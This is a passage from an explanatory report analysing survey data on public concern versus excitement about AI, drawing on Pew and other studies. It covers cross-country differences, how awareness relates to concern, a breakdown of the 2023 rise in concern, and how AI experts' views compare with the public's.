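Some of the low percentages partly reflect people who gave no answer. In India, 19% of all respondents were "more concerned", but a quarter didn't choose any of the three options. Among those who did, the figure was 26%. The same adjustment raises Turkey from 26% to about 33%, close to the median, but leaves South Korea at 16%.

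Survey methods also differed. Interviewers asked the question by telephone in 13 countries and face to face in ten. Pew relied mainly on online panels only in the United States and Australia, which are both among the three countries with the highest shares answering "more concerned". If speaking to an interviewer makes people less likely to give that answer, the other countries' shares are too low by comparison. Two countries are too few to show whether this happens, and Italy reached 50% by telephone.

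Translation also makes countries harder to compare, because the words for "concerned" and "excited" may be stronger in one language than in another, and a small difference could move many people into or out of the "equally" group. People in some countries may also be more likely to choose a middle answer on any subject. The gap between South Korea and the United States is probably too large for wording alone to explain, but a ranking of countries a few points apart means little.

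Across countries, income has no simple relationship with concern about AI. Poushter and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.81) between a country's GDP per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI, but they report no such correlation for concern. The median "more concerned" share was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. Some of the lowest shares were in South Korea and Israel, which are rich, and one of the highest was in Brazil, which is much poorer.

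Comparisons within a country are safer than comparisons between countries, since everyone in a country was surveyed in much the same way. In many countries, people who are online almost constantly were less likely to be more concerned than excited than people who use the internet less. The gap was especially wide in Greece, where 20% of almost constant users were more concerned, compared with 52% of people who use the internet less. Women were more likely than men to be more concerned in some countries, including the United Kingdom (47% to 32%). In about half of the countries, the same was true of people with less education compared with those with more.

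Age differences were even more common. In Greece, 59% of adults aged 50 and older were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35. The gap between these age groups in the United States was 7 points, the smallest in any country where Pew found a statistically significant difference. A year later, concern among Americans under 30 reached 55%.

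## Whether hearing or knowing more about AI changes the answer

Americans who have heard a lot about AI are less likely than others to be more concerned than excited about it. But overall concern did not fade as more people heard a lot about AI. Between December 2022 and June 2025, the share of adults who had heard a lot rose by 21 points, and the "more concerned" share rose by 12 points.

### Two measures of awareness

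From 2022 to 2025, Pew asked people whether they had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about AI. This measure of self-reported awareness depends on what each person counts as "a lot". In December 2022, Pew also gave respondents a quiz on which everyday products use AI.

The awareness quiz had six multiple-choice questions, on customer service, music, email, health products, online shopping and home devices. Each had one right answer, three wrong ones and a "not sure" option. On the hardest question, about email, 51% knew that AI helps sort out spam, while 13% thought it lets people schedule a message for later. The easiest question, which 68% got right, was about fitness trackers that analyze exercise and sleep.

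Kennedy and colleagues counted six right answers as high awareness, three to five as medium, and two or fewer as low. By that standard, 30% of adults scored high, 38% medium and 31% low.

People who got one question right tended to get the others right too, which suggests that the six questions measure much the same thing. But none was very hard, so the quiz doesn't distinguish well between people who know a lot. An engineer who builds AI systems and someone who often shops online could both get all six right. Willingness to guess may also affect the scores. Men were more likely than women to get all six right (38% to 23%), but women chose "not sure" more often on every question.

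How much people had heard about AI only partly matched how much they knew about it. Among those who had heard a lot, 47% got every question right, but 13% got two or fewer right. Among those who had heard a little, 29% got every question right, compared with 4% of those who had heard nothing.

### Concern by level of awareness

On both measures, the most aware group was the least concerned:

| Group | Date | More concerned | More excited |
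|---|---|---|---|
| High quiz score | Dec. 2022 | 31% | 21% |
| Medium quiz score | Dec. 2022 | 39% | 14% |
| Low quiz score | Dec. 2022 | 42% | 12% |
| Heard a lot | Dec. 2022 | 31% | 23% |
| Heard a lot | Aug. 2023 | 47% | 15% |
| Heard a little | Dec. 2022 | 39% | – |
| Heard a little | Aug. 2023 | 58% | 8% |

Pew lists no margins of error for the quiz groups, but given their size, a difference between two of them probably has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. High scorers were therefore clearly less concerned than everyone else, but the 3-point gap between medium and low scorers could be due to chance. Even among high scorers, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited.

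Pew Research Center repeated the comparison in August 2023, but only by self-reported awareness. People who had heard a lot about AI were still less concerned than those who had heard a little. Over the previous eight months, though, concern had risen by 16 points in the first group and 19 in the second. The first group was now more concerned than the second had been in the earlier survey.

### Awareness and the jump of 2023

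Between the two surveys, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33%. The share who had heard a little fell from 59% to 56%, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 10%, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023). The rise in the national "more concerned" share can be split into a composition effect, which comes from these groups growing or shrinking, and a within-group change, which comes from opinion shifting inside them.

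The calculation needs a figure for people who had heard nothing, which follows from the others because the national share is a weighted average of the three groups. Writing *x* for the "more concerned" percentage among those who had heard nothing:

December 2022: 0.26 × 31 + 0.59 × 39 + 0.15*x* = 38, so *x* ≈ 46

August 2023: 0.33 × 47 + 0.56 × 58 + 0.10*x* = 52, so *x* ≈ 40

These two results are rough because the group is small, which magnifies the effect of rounding in the published figures. With rounding alone, the result could be anywhere from about 40% to 53% in 2022 and from about 27% to 48% in 2023, so it is unclear whether concern in this group rose, fell or stayed the same.

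Now suppose that the groups had changed in size as they did, but that concern inside each had stayed at its December level:

0.33 × 31 + 0.56 × 39 + 0.10 × 46 ≈ 36.7

The published group sizes add up to only 99%, and correcting for that gives about 37%. The composition effect was about −1 point because the group that grew was the least concerned. The within-group change was about +15 points, more than the whole rise. The level of concern among people who had heard nothing is uncertain, but only about 5% of adults left that group, so a 7-point error would change the result by less than half a point.

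Some people moved between groups, but that can't explain much of the rise in concern within each group. Suppose everyone who newly reported hearing a lot about AI had come from the "a little" group, and 39% of them were more concerned than excited, as in that group in December. The share among those who had heard a lot would then have risen from 31% to 33%. It actually rose to 47%.

Hearing about AI could still have made people more concerned. Someone who said "a lot" in both December and August could have heard far more about AI in between, and far more alarming things. The question doesn't measure what people heard, or how much they heard beyond "a lot".

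### Awareness since 2023

The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI kept growing after the jump, to 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, while the "more concerned" share stayed flat. If concern within each awareness group had stayed at its August 2023 level, growing awareness would have lowered the national "more concerned" share by at most about a point by June 2025. People moving from "a little" to "a lot" would have lowered it, but people moving from "nothing" to "a little" would probably have raised it.

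The plateau is therefore consistent with awareness having a modest calming effect or none, but harder to reconcile with a strong alarming effect. The share of adults who had heard a lot grew by 14 percentage points over those two years. If hearing more had made half of these additional people "more concerned", the national share who were "more concerned" would have risen by 7 points, unless other people had become less concerned.

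Some age groups did become less concerned, so it is worth comparing awareness and concern by age. The figures for awareness come from Kennedy and colleagues for 2022 and from Kennedy and colleagues for 2025:

| Age | Heard a lot, 2022 | Heard a lot, 2025 | Change in awareness (points) | Change in "more concerned" share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 62% | +29 | +18 |
| 30–49 | 29% | 51% | +22 | +14 |
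| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | +17 | +9 |
| 65 and older | 19% | 32% | +13 | +11 |

In both years, older people had heard less about AI and were more concerned, which fits the idea that awareness makes people less concerned. But concern rose most in the two age groups whose awareness grew most, which suggests the opposite, though with only four groups this may be a coincidence. There is no such pattern by education. The share who had heard a lot rose by 25 points among college graduates without a postgraduate degree and by 19 among people with no more than a high school diploma, but concern rose by about the same amount in both groups between 2021 and 2025.

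The share of young adults more concerned than excited about AI kept rising after Pew's 2025 survey, reaching 55% in June 2026. Gallup found a steeper change among people aged 18 to 29, with the share who thought AI did more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Over the same two years, the share of all adults who considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%, with increases in every age group.

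More Americans also have direct experience of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question between the two surveys. If familiarity makes people less concerned, the effect has been too weak or too recent to show in the national figures.

### What AI experts answered

People who work on AI know far more about it than even the best-informed members of the public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 1,013 AI experts Pew's question between August and October 2024. Among these experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public that August, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned.

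To find the experts, Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, on subjects including business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. It looked for email addresses of those in the United States and asked them to confirm that they lived there and that their work related to AI. Pew did not weight their answers, because no reliable figures exist for the makeup of the profession. The percentages therefore describe only the people who replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply.

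Among the experts, 53% of men but only 30% of women were more excited than concerned. Since the overall figure was 47%, about a quarter of the experts surveyed must have been women. With equal numbers of men and women, about 42% of the experts would have been more excited, still nearly four times the public's share. The large number of men therefore can't explain most of the difference between the experts and the public.

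Knowledge may not explain why AI experts view the technology more favorably than the public does. People who choose a career in AI presumably liked it already, and those who came to dislike it may have left the field. Experts also have more to gain, with 76% expecting AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Their views also seem to depend on where they work. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

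Experts were also at least as concerned as the public about some of the risks. McClain and colleagues found that 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Experts were much less concerned about job losses, with 25% highly concerned compared with 56% of the public.

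Education has a similarly mixed relationship with views of particular uses of AI. In August 2023, Pew Research Center found that 46% of college graduates thought AI did more to help than hurt doctors in providing good care, compared with 32% of other adults. But graduates were also more likely to think it did more to hurt than help people keep their information private (59%, compared with 50% of other adults).

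People who know a lot about AI can also be pessimistic about its effect on work. In a German study reported by the science news service idw, about 43% of people with very good knowledge of AI expected that it could soon take over their work. The project leader, Peter Buxmann of TU Darmstadt, argued that worries about AI don't come mainly from a lack of information.

### Why the link with awareness may not be causal

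People who have heard a lot about AI differ from others in ways that could affect their feelings about it. In December 2022, 37% of men and 17% of women had heard a lot, and women tend to be more concerned. Younger people and people with more education had also heard more, and both groups were less concerned at the time.

The effect of age and gender can be roughly estimated from the published figures. If concern depended only on gender, with the 6-point gap between men and women that Pew found in 2021, people who had heard a lot would have been about 1.4 points less concerned than people who had heard a little, because more of them were men. The same calculation for age gives about 1.3 points. The actual gap in December 2022 was 8 points, so other differences must account for most of it.

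Interest in technology may well explain why people who have heard more about AI are more excited about it. Among people who said that enjoying new technology described them very or extremely well, 38% had heard a lot about AI, compared with 11% of those who said it described them poorly. Someone who enjoys new technology will probably read more about AI and be more excited about it, even if the reading doesn't change their view. Excitement about AI could also lead people to look for news of it.

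The same problem affects comparisons in other countries. Poushter and colleagues found that in many of the 25 countries they studied, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But Poushter and colleagues also found that people who had heard a lot were more often young, male, well educated and online almost constantly.

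In the United States, the direction of the relationship even depends on which groups one compares. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey from June and July 2026 that asked people how much they had heard about AI and what impact they expected it to have on the country over the next 10 years:

| Group | Heard at least a moderate amount | Expect a negative impact |
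|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 89% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and older | 69% | 30% |
| Used AI many times or almost daily in the past month | 91% | 29% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 53% | 54% |

Young adults had heard more about AI than older adults and were more negative about it, while frequent users had heard more than non-users and were less negative. Neither comparison isolates the effect of hearing about AI, because the groups also differ in many other ways.

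A regression can reduce this problem by comparing people who are alike on several traits. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), based on a survey of about 1,230 US adults, links concern about AI to previous use of chatbots, trust in science and gender. But a regression can adjust only for what a survey measures. If people try chatbots because they are already relaxed about AI, previous use will be associated with lower concern even if using a chatbot does not change anyone's opinion.

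### Studies that follow the same people

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether their views change after they learn more. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of this kind from the Netherlands in 2023, the year American concern jumped. The researchers asked 1,212 people about ChatGPT early in the year, and 750 of them stayed in the study until the autumn. They also used a language model to rate how positive or negative 2,056 Dutch news articles about the chatbot were.

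The researchers used each person's choice of news outlets to estimate how much coverage of ChatGPT they had seen in the four weeks before each survey. They then tested whether this exposure predicted later answers, taking the person's earlier view into account. Exposure helped people hear of ChatGPT. Among otherwise average people who had not yet heard of it, the model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But neither positive nor negative coverage had a statistically significant effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse.

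This is better evidence than a comparison of groups at one moment, but Dubèl and colleagues inferred what people had read from their usual outlets, and such rough estimates make real effects harder to detect. The coverage also became less negative during the year, and people's views became slightly more positive, so the study can't show how the Dutch would have reacted to a surge in alarming news. The findings also may not apply to Americans.

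*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found a similar pattern in Europe. People who were interested in AI and searched for information about it were more aware of EU regulation, but this awareness did not lead directly to support for legal requirements.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 U.S. adults in early 2026 and again four months later, in mid-2026. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. Individual views could have shifted in opposite directions and largely cancelled out, and four months is a short time for opinions to change.

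The same survey casts some doubt on self-reported awareness as a measure. It asked people twice how much they had heard, and the correlation between their answers was only 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Some people had no doubt heard more in the meantime, but others probably just judged the same amount differently. Such inconsistency tends to make differences between groups look smaller. If Pew's question has the same weakness, the true gap in concern between people who have heard a lot and those who have heard a little may be larger than the published one.

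Concern and excitement can also fade together. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. In that time, their self-rated dependence on AI rose, while their average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and for negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. The sample is far too small to represent the public, but Pew's question could miss a change like this because it doesn't measure how strong either feeling is.

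A more direct test would track what people know about AI. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* describes a project that uses six surveys over one year to measure objective knowledge, perceived knowledge and attitudes. Such data could show whether people's attitudes shift before or after they learn more.

Something else could change both how much people hear or know about AI and how concerned they are. An experiment would avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives information. For example, Pew could show half of its respondents a short explanation of how chatbots work just before the concern question, and compare their answers with those of the other half. The result would apply only to the information shown, since an article about layoffs would probably affect people differently from an article about cancer screening.
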